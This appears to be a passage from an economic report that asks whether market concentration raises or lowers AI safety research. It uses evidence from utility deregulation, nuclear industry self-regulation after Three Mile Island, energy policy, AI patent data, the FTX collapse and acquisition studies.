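These figures seem to show that less concentration means less research. One reason could be size, since large utilities do more research than small ones. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, collected estimates of how research rises with a utility's size and concluded that splitting up large utilities could greatly reduce research.

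That conclusion depends on whether research spending rises faster than a utility's size. Suppose a utility that is 1 per cent larger spends *e* per cent more on research. If one utility splits into four equal parts, total research spending is multiplied by 4 × (1/4)^*e*, or 4^(1 − *e*).

| Estimate of *e* | Period of the data | Effect of a four-way split on total research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.61 (highest) | around 1970 | −57% |
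| 1.29 | around 1970 | −33% |
| 0.96 | 1990s, before deregulation | +6% |
| 0.84 (lowest) | 1990s, after deregulation | +25% |

Under the estimates from the 1990s, each of the four companies would do less research than the original did, but together they would do slightly more. Size alone therefore can't explain a fall of 70 or 80 per cent. However, these estimates come from comparing different utilities at one time, which may be a poor guide to what happens when one of them splits.

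The change in how utilities paid for research is a better explanation. Cohen and Sanyal (2005), in *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, describe research under the old system as essentially costless and riskless for the utility. If the state regulator approved a project, customers paid for it through their bills. Suppose a $10 million project would save the industry $15 million, including $3 million for the utility that did the research. A regulated monopoly could charge its customers for the project, but a utility that had to match its rivals' prices would lose $7 million on it.

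Regulators also wanted some kinds of research for their own reasons, and a utility could win their favour by doing it. But a monopoly had little reason to do research for profit, because the regulator would probably pass any cost savings on to customers.

The timing supports this explanation. American utilities made their first large cuts to research while most still had their local monopolies, so the number of companies competing for each customer had barely changed. But the utilities had become less confident that they would recover the money.

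Britain's local electricity networks provide the clearest comparison. They remained regional monopolies after privatisation, because building two sets of cables down the same street would be wasteful. Their research spending nevertheless fell to a very low level. From 2005 the regulator let them charge customers for up to 90 per cent of their innovation spending, within a limit of 1 per cent of turnover, and spending recovered. A second scheme offered up to £500 million between 2010 and 2015. Research spending rose when the rule about who paid for it changed, although market structure stayed the same throughout.

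Competition itself may also have reduced research, but this is less certain. Cohen and Sanyal's 2005 paper, with data up to 1997, found that actual competition increased research and only the expectation of deregulation reduced it. Their 2009 paper, with data up to 2000, found that competition reduced research too. The later result deserves more weight, because retail competition had hardly begun by 1997. In either case, the electricity monopolies that paid for research had a regulator who approved the expense. A dominant AI company would have no such regulator, so its safety research would still have to compete with other uses of the money.

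### Which research suffered

Utilities cut joint and long-term projects first. Many moved money to private projects that would soon lower their own costs. Their contributions to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the whole industry, fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, according to GAO. Twelve of the 80 companies left EPRI.

Telephone companies made a similar change. A study reviewed by Jamasb and Pollitt found that 17 former European telephone monopolies published fewer scientific papers and filed more patents as competition approached. An analyst who counted only patents would have concluded that research was flourishing.

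Of the research electric utilities do, environmental research most resembles AI safety research, since most of the benefit goes to people other than the company's owners. Sanyal's *Powering a Green Progress* (2004) measured what American utilities spent on it from 1989 to 1997, excluding work that environmental rules required. The projects included ways to reduce nitrogen oxides and make power lines safer for birds.

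Sanyal estimates that deregulation reduced this research by 29 per cent for each standard deviation of change, taking all the changes in the market together. But environmental research fell less sharply than research on generating electricity. Its share of utilities' research fell in the states that deregulated most but rose in the others, where utilities cut other research faster.

Sanyal also tried to separate the effects of deregulation, competition and environmental law. States with more effective competition had more environmental research, which partly offset the effect of deregulation. But the index used to measure competition mixes real competition, such as how many customers have switched supplier, with rules meant to encourage it. The result for environmental law is easier to interpret. The Clean Air Act set new limits for certain boilers from 1995, and each boiler it covered was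 associated with about $39,000 more environmental research a year.

The dollar figure is probably too high. About two-thirds of the yearly records show no environmental research. Sanyal's statistical model handles these by letting a utility's desired spending fall below zero, so its estimates overstate changes in actual spending. Sanyal also writes that 1 per cent more boilers means 13 per cent more research, but the figures in the paper imply 0.13 per cent. Even so, a pollution rule seems to have led utilities to study pollution while they were cutting nearly everything else.

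### Less research and cleaner power

Lower spending did not necessarily mean less progress. In Britain, the former monopoly's successors practically stopped patenting, but wind and solar patents rose sharply as public funding for those technologies grew, and big international equipment makers patented more. Across Europe, energy patents rose between 1995 and 2007 while the utilities' share of them fell from 30 to 3 per cent. American equipment makers may have done worse. One study that Jamasb and Pollitt cite found that these firms' innovation fell by about 20 per cent after a 1992 law opened the wholesale market.

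Some of the lost research may not have been worth its cost. Much of Britain's cut was in nuclear research, and an earlier study by Pollitt and David Newbery attributed about a third of the benefit of privatisation to ending the programme of building nuclear plants. Another third came from lower emissions, helped by the move from coal to gas. British producers cut emissions while doing less research, because they could switch to a cleaner technology that already existed. As long as there are known safety methods left to adopt, AI companies could likewise make their products safer without raising the share of research spending they devote to safety.

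### Sharing safety research after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within weeks, the utilities set up a committee of senior executives to direct the industry's response. *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, written later that year by Selby, the chairman of a Michigan utility, describes two new bodies.

Staff at EPRI's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center reconstructed the accident from instrument charts and computer records, without relying on anybody's memory, and published a 380-page report by the end of July. They found about two dozen contributing factors and concluded that changing almost any one of them would have prevented the damage. They wanted the industry to concentrate on a few that mattered at most plants rather than fix all of them, because some remedies would interfere with others.

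The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, sets standards for running them and accredits training. It shares what it learns at one plant with the others. Research and inspection support each other, since inspectors find the problems that researchers need to study. But an analyst measuring safety's share of research spending would count only the research body.

The utilities paid for both. EPRI depended on their contributions, and regulators generally let them recover research costs from customers, so households probably paid for much of the safety research in the end. EPRI lost nearly 30 per cent of its contributions as competition approached in the 1990s. INPO survived that period, and every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to it.

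### Why the utilities cooperated

A serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power in the United States, so each utility depended on the others to operate safely. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, named for this dependence, recounts the history of INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. Devanney, a critic of the official nuclear regulator, points out that American liability law also tied the utilities together financially, because the plants in effect insured one another.

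Suppose 50 utilities would each lose $200 million if any plant had a serious accident, and a $50 million research programme would reduce the chance of one by 2 percentage points. The programme is worth $4 million to each utility and $200 million to all of them together. None would pay for it alone, but all would gain if each paid $1 million. If the same total loss of $10 billion were split equally among three companies, the programme would be worth about $67 million to each, and any one of them would be willing to pay for it alone. Concentration would help get the research funded in this case because the industry itself bears the harm.

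With 50 utilities, each is tempted to let the other 49 pay. Insurance and embarrassment both helped to prevent this. Selby expected INPO membership to become a condition of the industry's improved insurance, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would now find it almost impossible to get cover. INPO keeps its plant ratings private, but once a year it shows the utilities' chief executives a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

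Cooperation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was easier because most utilities had regional monopolies in 1979 and lost no customers by telling each other how to run a reactor. But INPO kept its members after many states introduced competition, so monopoly may have mattered more for starting it than for keeping it going.

Safety also turned out to be profitable. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites MIT research from 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. This profit motive limits what we can conclude from the example. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, found that after accidents around the world, companies more often adopted changes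 that also made plants run better, such as clearer procedures. They were slower to spend on preventing an uncertain disaster, such as a flood.

The presidential commission on the accident concluded that obeying government rules wasn't enough and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards, as Pate recalls in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*. Blandford and May agree that companies need their own culture of safety but also consider a strong, independent regulator necessary. INPO could therefore owe some of its success to a government agency with the power to close a plant.

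Of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and most had never built a reactor, so it is too early to say that cooperation has failed. But a start-up with no working plant has less to lose from another company's accident than a utility with ten plants, and so has less reason to cooperate.

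AI companies have a weaker reason to cooperate than the nuclear utilities had. If a chatbot causes a scandal, rivals can gain its users the same day. In 1979, a household near Three Mile Island couldn't change its electricity company. An accident at one AI company would hurt the others only if it were bad enough to turn governments or the public against AI as a whole. A shared body could help prevent such accidents, but its members would have to trust rivals with information about their models.

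### Why a tax on harm is not enough

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Acemoglu, Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, found that the best policy combines a tax on pollution with subsidies for clean research. Both are needed because polluters ignore the harm they do and researchers ignore how much their work will help the people who build on it later.

Suppose a car company can improve its petrol engine, which would earn it $60 million and do $10 million of harm. Or it can develop a battery, which would earn it $40 million and help other researchers make advances worth another $30 million. Society gains $50 million from the engine and $70 million from the battery. A tax equal to the harm cuts the company's profit on the engine to $50 million, so it still chooses the engine. A tax of more than $20 million would make it choose the battery, but that is over twice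 the harm, and drivers who had no alternative yet would pay too much. With a $10 million tax and a battery subsidy of a little over $10 million, the company chooses the battery and nobody is overcharged. A subsidy of more than $20 million would also work alone, but it would give people no reason to drive existing petrol cars less.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, simplifies Acemoglu's model of why researchers neglect a technology that isn't in use yet. In Kortum's version, innovating on the new technology is easier by a factor *z*. The new technology takes over with probability *p* a year, innovations arrive at a rate *a*, and the interest rate is *r*. The fraction of research that goes to the new technology is

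[(*z* − 1)*p* − *r*] / (*za*)

If it is twice as easy to innovate on electric cars, their chance of taking over is 10 per cent a year, *a* is 0.2 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the market devotes 12.5 per cent of research to them. A planner would devote all of it. The market again does less because others may improve on an invention before it earns anything, but Kortum doubts that this is what really limits research on new technologies. More people working on batteries might attract others, because they would learn from each other, so the field could instead lack a critical mass of researchers. A subsidy would help in that case too.

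Clean energy may need only a temporary subsidy. If clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, researchers choose the clean one without a subsidy once it is ahead. Acemoglu and his colleagues also found that delay is expensive, because the dirty technology's lead keeps growing. Researchers probably wouldn't switch to AI safety in the same way, since safer methods don't replace capable models, so support for safety research might have to be permanent.

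| Policy in energy | Counterpart in AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on carbon | Legal liability for harm, or insurance premiums that rise with risk | No meter measures AI harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Subsidy for clean research | Grants or free computing power for safety research | Some of the work may mainly improve capabilities |
| Charge on all electricity to fund shared research | Levy on AI computing to fund shared safety research | Somebody has to choose the projects |

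American officials and utility managers suggested the charge in the last row when EPRI's income was falling. Because it would apply to all electricity entering the grid, a company couldn't gain an advantage by refusing to contribute. The gas industry had a similar charge, but pipeline companies could pay less if competition had forced them to discount their rates. An AI levy would need to avoid such exceptions. If five companies each spent $10 billion a year on computing, a 1 per cent levy would raise $500 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and security in 2025.

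Governments can also subsidise the use of a technology, hoping that companies will do more research as the market grows. The evidence that this works is mixed. Jamasb and Pollitt cite one study in which the number of renewable energy patents was only weakly related to the capacity installed, and another in which 10 per cent more wind power worldwide was associated with about 6 per cent more wind innovation in a typical country. For AI, as for drugs, a bigger market would probably encourage product development more than basic research.

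Jamasb and Pollitt also warn that a sudden increase in funding may achieve little for years, because it takes time to train researchers. AI safety is already short of researchers, so a large, sudden subsidy might mostly raise their salaries.

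## Using patents and funding shocks to test for cause

Safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences rose more than eightfold between 2022 and 2026, and ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated in some of the same years. This overlap does not show that concentration raised safety's share. From 2019 to 2026, the safety share has a correlation of 0.91 with the calendar year, so it would correlate strongly with almost anything that rose steadily over the period.

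### What else changed

The subjects of safety papers changed while AI models were becoming much more capable and the public was starting to use them. Silva found that the share of safety papers on how models work fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while the share on attacking, defending or restricting models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The 2020 percentages probably rest on fewer than 50 papers, but the change is too big to be chance. Chatbots gave researchers something to attack and millions of users to protect, and would have done so however many companies made them.

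Companies also faced growing demands for responsible development from regulators, civil society and their own employees, according to Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, argue that companies adopt responsible AI principles partly to attract scientists who care about those principles.

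A confounder is something that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Suppose each new generation of models raises the safety share by 2 percentage points, because there are more dangers to study, and raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by 200 points, because fewer companies can afford to build the models. The safety share would then rise by 1 percentage point for every 100 points of HHI, even if concentration had no effect on it.

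Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing companies that faced different incentives in the same year, or by finding an event unrelated to the research that changed who paid for it. Patents are useful for the first approach because they record owners and dates over several decades.

### How to find AI safety patents

Patent offices sort inventions with shared codes. *Computing Arrangements Based on Specific Computational Models* (2025), from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, lists two codes closely related to safety, both dating from 2023. G06N 5/045 covers explainable and interpretable AI, and G06N 3/094 covers adversarial learning, which can make a model resist attacks but also includes training two competing networks to generate images. The list has no code for alignment, oversight or monitoring, so a search by code alone would miss much of the subject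 and return many patents on image generation.

The analyst therefore has to add keywords. WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index* pairs key phrases with codes for AI techniques such as fuzzy logic, and the analyst could write similar pairs for safety. The word "safety" is a poor start because it would also match patents that use AI to make other things safe, such as a camera that spots factory workers without helmets. ETO excludes this kind of work when it counts papers. Its method, which would also suit patents, is to write keyword rules, keep only those that are right at least 74 per cent of the time, and train a classifier on the rough labels they produce.

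AI patents are difficult to identify. For *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) searched 15.4 million American patents and applications published from 1976 to 2023. The classifier for the first version of their dataset was trained to tell clear examples of AI, collected using codes and keywords, from unrelated documents. For the update, the researchers added borderline cases labelled by hand. Of the documents labelled as machine learning in at least one version, 70 per cent were labelled that way in only one. In a hand-checked sample of documents that only one version labelled as AI, the new version had a precision of 68 per cent and a recall of 79 per cent, up from 50 and 21 per cent. The dataset divides AI into eight technologies but has no category for safety.

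No one seems to have published a count of AI safety patents. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) comes closest, covering 28 patents. Explainability appears in 13 of them, fairness in 11 and security in 2.

Ahmed and colleagues counted how often American patents cite research on responsible AI, by which they mean research on AI's ethical, social and legal aspects. Between 2010 and 2022, 246 patents cited 88 such papers by company researchers, and 983 patents cited 396 by academics. By comparison, patents cited 7,532 company papers and 15,236 academic papers on conventional AI. Part of the gap arises because researchers wrote fewer papers on responsible AI. A patent that cites this research isn't necessarily a safety patent, since one for a more capable chatbot may cite a paper on bias.

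### Who owns AI patents

Samsung applied for the most AI patents worldwide in 2025, with 2,162, followed by Huawei with 1,822 and Google with 1,672, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). OpenAI filed 27 applications in the United States, Anthropic filed 7, and xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had none.

WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counts generative AI patent families, each of which groups all the filings for one invention. The Japanese company SoftBank owns the most, with 2,985, nearly all published in 2025. It therefore owns at most 7.9 per cent of the 37,808 families published that year. If no owner has a larger share, the HHI can't exceed 7.9 × 100, or 790, so ownership is unconcentrated by the Justice Department's thresholds. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) finds AI patents highly concentrated because it compares countries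 instead of individual owners. It finds that China has the most patents and that American patents have the most influence on later inventions.

Neither result provides much evidence about concentration in frontier research. OpenAI used more computing power than any of the other four leading developers at the end of 2025, yet it had filed only 35 patents worldwide, mostly on product features. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed.

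### How patents can mislead

Patents miss a lot of safety work because safety researchers often give their methods away and companies may use them without patenting anything. Ahmed and colleagues mention IBM's free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. But patents also miss capabilities work that companies keep secret, so the safety share of patents could understate or overstate safety's share of AI research.

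Patent counts for recent years are unreliable because offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, and some take much longer. In April 2026, the series in Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) still ended in 2021. SoftBank filed nearly all its generative AI patents in 2023, so an analyst who used publication dates would look for the cause two years too late.

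Research also takes time to influence inventors. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, found that responsible AI papers took up to eight years to reach patents, but could reach shared software within one year. The surge in safety papers since 2024 may therefore barely appear in patents before the 2030s.

The safety share of AI patents can also change because the mix of countries changes. China produced about three-quarters of the generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, and Chinese applicants file mostly at home. Suppose safety makes up 5 per cent of American AI patents and 1 per cent of Chinese ones. If China's part of the total rises from half to three-quarters, the combined safety share falls from 3 to 2 per cent, even though nobody has changed what they work on. To reduce this effect, an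 analyst could count only inventions published in at least two jurisdictions, which are usually more valuable. But these made up only about 9 per cent of generative AI families in 2025, and the rule would leave out recent inventions whose owners haven't yet filed abroad.

### Borrowing the test from car patents

The firm-level test that economists used for clean and dirty car engines avoids some of these problems, because it follows each company over time. For AI, let *a* be a company's new safety patents divided by its new capabilities patents in one period. Let *b* be the same ratio for the patents it has accumulated, and let *z* measure its incentive to do safety research. Acemoglu's equation then becomes

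ln(*a*/*b*) = company effect + period effect − *ρ* ln *b* + *χ* ln *z* + *λ* × (change in ln *z*) + error

The company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as founders who care about safety, and the period effect accounts for anything that affects every company equally, such as better models or public alarm. The remaining variation shows whether companies whose incentives changed more also changed their research more.

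Path dependence, *δ*, is 1 − *ρ* because new patents depend on (1 − *ρ*) ln *b* once ln *b* is moved to the right-hand side. If *ρ* is 1, past research makes no difference. If *ρ* is 0.8, a company with twice the accumulated ratio of safety to capabilities research files 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as many new safety patents for each capabilities patent. For cars, *ρ* was 0.81.

In the long run, the ratio of safety to capabilities patents becomes the same among new patents as among accumulated ones, so the left-hand side becomes zero and the effect of the incentive is *χ*/*ρ*. If *χ* were 0.4 and *ρ* were 0.8, a 10 per cent stronger incentive would eventually raise this ratio by about 5 per cent.

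Acemoglu assumes that accumulated knowledge loses 20 per cent of its value each year. If a company with 10 safety patents and 100 capabilities patents files 3 more safety patents and 40 more capabilities ones, its discounted totals at the start of the next year would be 11 for safety and 120 for capabilities.

The company effect in the equation also removes the bias that arises when a company consistently patents a smaller share of its safety inventions than of its capabilities inventions, such as a tenth compared with half. But it can't correct for a change in secrecy, so a company that stopped patenting its capabilities research would appear to have turned towards safety.

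Researchers need to include the company effect, because otherwise a company that has always favoured safety looks like evidence of path dependence. But including it with only a few periods of data tends to make the estimate of path dependence too low. Researchers therefore need a long record, which AI safety patents don't yet have.

### What data AI would need

For cars, *z* was the fuel price, which differed between companies because they sold in different countries. Acemoglu also describes a study by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues that used Germany's Hartz reforms, which weakened workers' protections. Automation patents fell after the reforms, as the theory predicts when labour becomes cheaper or easier to hire.

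For *z*, an analyst needs a measure that differs between companies, such as concentration in the markets where each one already sold its products. The HHI of the whole AI industry has only one value per year, so the period effect would absorb it. Suppose two AI suppliers merge and raise the HHI for AI sold to banks by 1,000 points. The average HHI would rise by 800 points for another supplier that earned 80 per cent of its revenue from banks, and by 200 for one that earned 20 per cent. If concentration matters, the supplier that earned more of its revenue from banks should change its research more.

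This test requires data on each company's revenue by market before the merger and on its safety and capabilities patents by filing date, with subsidiaries matched to their parents. Matching on this scale is possible, since Ahmed and Jia linked the published AI principles of more than 8,700 firms to their job advertisements, papers and patents.

The harder problem is that the companies people most want to study file few patents. If 3 per cent of AI patents concerned safety, Samsung's 682 American applications in 2025 would include about 20 on safety, OpenAI's 27 about one, and Anthropic's 7 probably none. Zero has no logarithm, so Acemoglu adds 1 to each number in the car data before taking logs. This makes going from no safety patents to one count as much as going from 99 to 199. The choice can matter a lot. In his automation data, a different treatment of zeros moved the best technology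 ratio from 0.82 to 0.40 of the market's.

A patent test could cover Samsung, Google and IBM, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Using conference papers instead of patents in the same equation would give larger counts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* records affiliations for safety papers, but someone would still have to record them for the tens of thousands of other papers.

### The collapse of FTX

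The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable Future Fund collapsed with it. The fund had started that February and aimed to spend up to $1 billion within the year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (PYMNTS, *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*). FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations (*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*), but $500 million of that was for Anthropic. The fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety.

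An alleged fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX caused the loss of funding, so the loss had nothing to do with the quality of anybody's research. That makes it the cleanest funding shock available. An analyst could compare researchers whose grants FTX had promised but not paid with those who already had their money. Suppose each group wrote 20 safety papers in the year before the collapse, and a year later the first group writes 22 and the second writes 40. The second group's growth would match the real trend, since safety papers at the leading conferences roughly doubled from 2022 to 2023. So losing the grants would have reduced the first group's output by 45 per cent.

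Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The evidence so far consists of individual cases, such as that of Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science who had to leave Cambridge. The groups may also be too small to show an effect. CryptoRank's *Academic world in panic as collapse of FTX leaves grants in jeopardy* mentions at least 20 university researchers with grants above $100,000, and not all of them worked on AI. If 20 papers a year became 10, the drop could still be due to chance.

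The comparison group was affected too. Howcroft reports that some researchers who had received their money were trying to pay it back before a court ordered them to. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from people who had lost grants, so some of them may have lost little. OpenAI also released ChatGPT the same month, which created new jobs for people who understood language models.

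FTX's collapse reduced total funding for safety research and also left Open Philanthropy with one fewer rival funder. A fall in safety research would therefore be evidence about the amount of funding, not its concentration. Researchers' choice of topics would tell us more about the effect of concentration. If researchers who moved from FTX funding to Open Philanthropy funding also moved towards the topics Open Philanthropy favours, while others with similar interests did not, that would suggest that a dominant funder narrows the field. If they continued the same work, that would be evidence against such narrowing.

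### Breakups, hires and public programmes

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. The closest comparison group for that team is safety researchers at other frontier companies. Ahmed and colleagues cite reports that several technology firms had already cut their responsible AI teams by 2023. An analyst could follow the members of these teams and count their later safety papers, but there seems to be no published estimate of how the cuts affected that output.

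Managers rarely break up a team at random. OpenAI's team had already lost arguments over chips, and its leaders had resigned, so its output might have fallen anyway. Some members moved to other teams, where they may have continued their work unseen. The number of companies also stayed the same, so a breakup can show that managers' decisions matter but not that concentration influences those decisions.

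Researchers recruited in large hiring drives, such as Meta's in 2025, can be compared with colleagues who had similar records but stayed where they were. The main confounder in this comparison is secrecy, because a researcher who moves from a university to a company may publish less while doing just as much safety work. Those who accept an offer may also have already wanted to change subjects.

Acquisitions test the effect of concentration more directly, but only if they remove an independent decision-maker. SpaceX's purchase of xAI didn't, because SpaceX wasn't a rival AI laboratory. "Killer Acquisitions" compared acquired drug projects that overlapped with the acquirer's products with those that didn't, but nobody seems to have made the same comparison in AI.

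New public programmes allow a good comparison between funded and rejected applicants. The UK's Alignment Project funded 60 projects after expert review. Applicants who just missed out probably resemble those who just got in, so a later difference between the two groups would mostly reflect the money. The grants are too recent for results, and with 60 winners, there may be only a dozen or so applicants close to the cutoff on each side. Rejected applicants may also find money elsewhere, which would make the programme look less useful than it was. Like the FTX collapse, a new programme changes both the amount of money and the number of funders at once.

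### Comparing completed and abandoned acquisitions

The design most likely to give an answer about companies would compare completed acquisitions between developers that do similar AI research with ones that fell through for reasons unrelated to research, such as a buyer losing its financing. Deals that competition authorities blocked would be a poor comparison, because officials try to block the ones that most threaten competition.

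The analyst would measure each pair of companies' combined safety share for two years before the deal and three years after it, using the same definition of safety research throughout. Staff and computing power would be better measures than papers, since a buyer may change what the company it acquires can publish. If the share rose from 6 to 9 per cent after completed deals and from 6 to 8 per cent after abandoned ones, the estimated effect of acquisition would be 1 percentage point rather than 3.

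If the share of research devoted to safety rose after completed deals compared with abandoned ones, that would be evidence against the expectation that dominant companies neglect safety. This holds only if the amount of safety research didn't fall, because closing capabilities projects also raises the share. A relative fall in the share would be evidence against the expectation that concentration helps, especially after deals that left the buyer with no serious rival, since people who hold that view expect the largest gain in those cases.

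The study would need many deals to detect a small effect. In the earlier example based on the portfolio model, a merger between two of four companies raised the safety share by only 0.8 points. If changes in the share typically vary by about 4 points from one pair of companies to another, it would take about 200 completed and 200 abandoned deals for an effect of that size to be twice its standard error. An effect of 3 points would need only about 15 of each. With 20 of each, a result of zero would be good evidence against changes of more than about 2.5 points in either direction, but not against the small rise that the portfolio model predicts.
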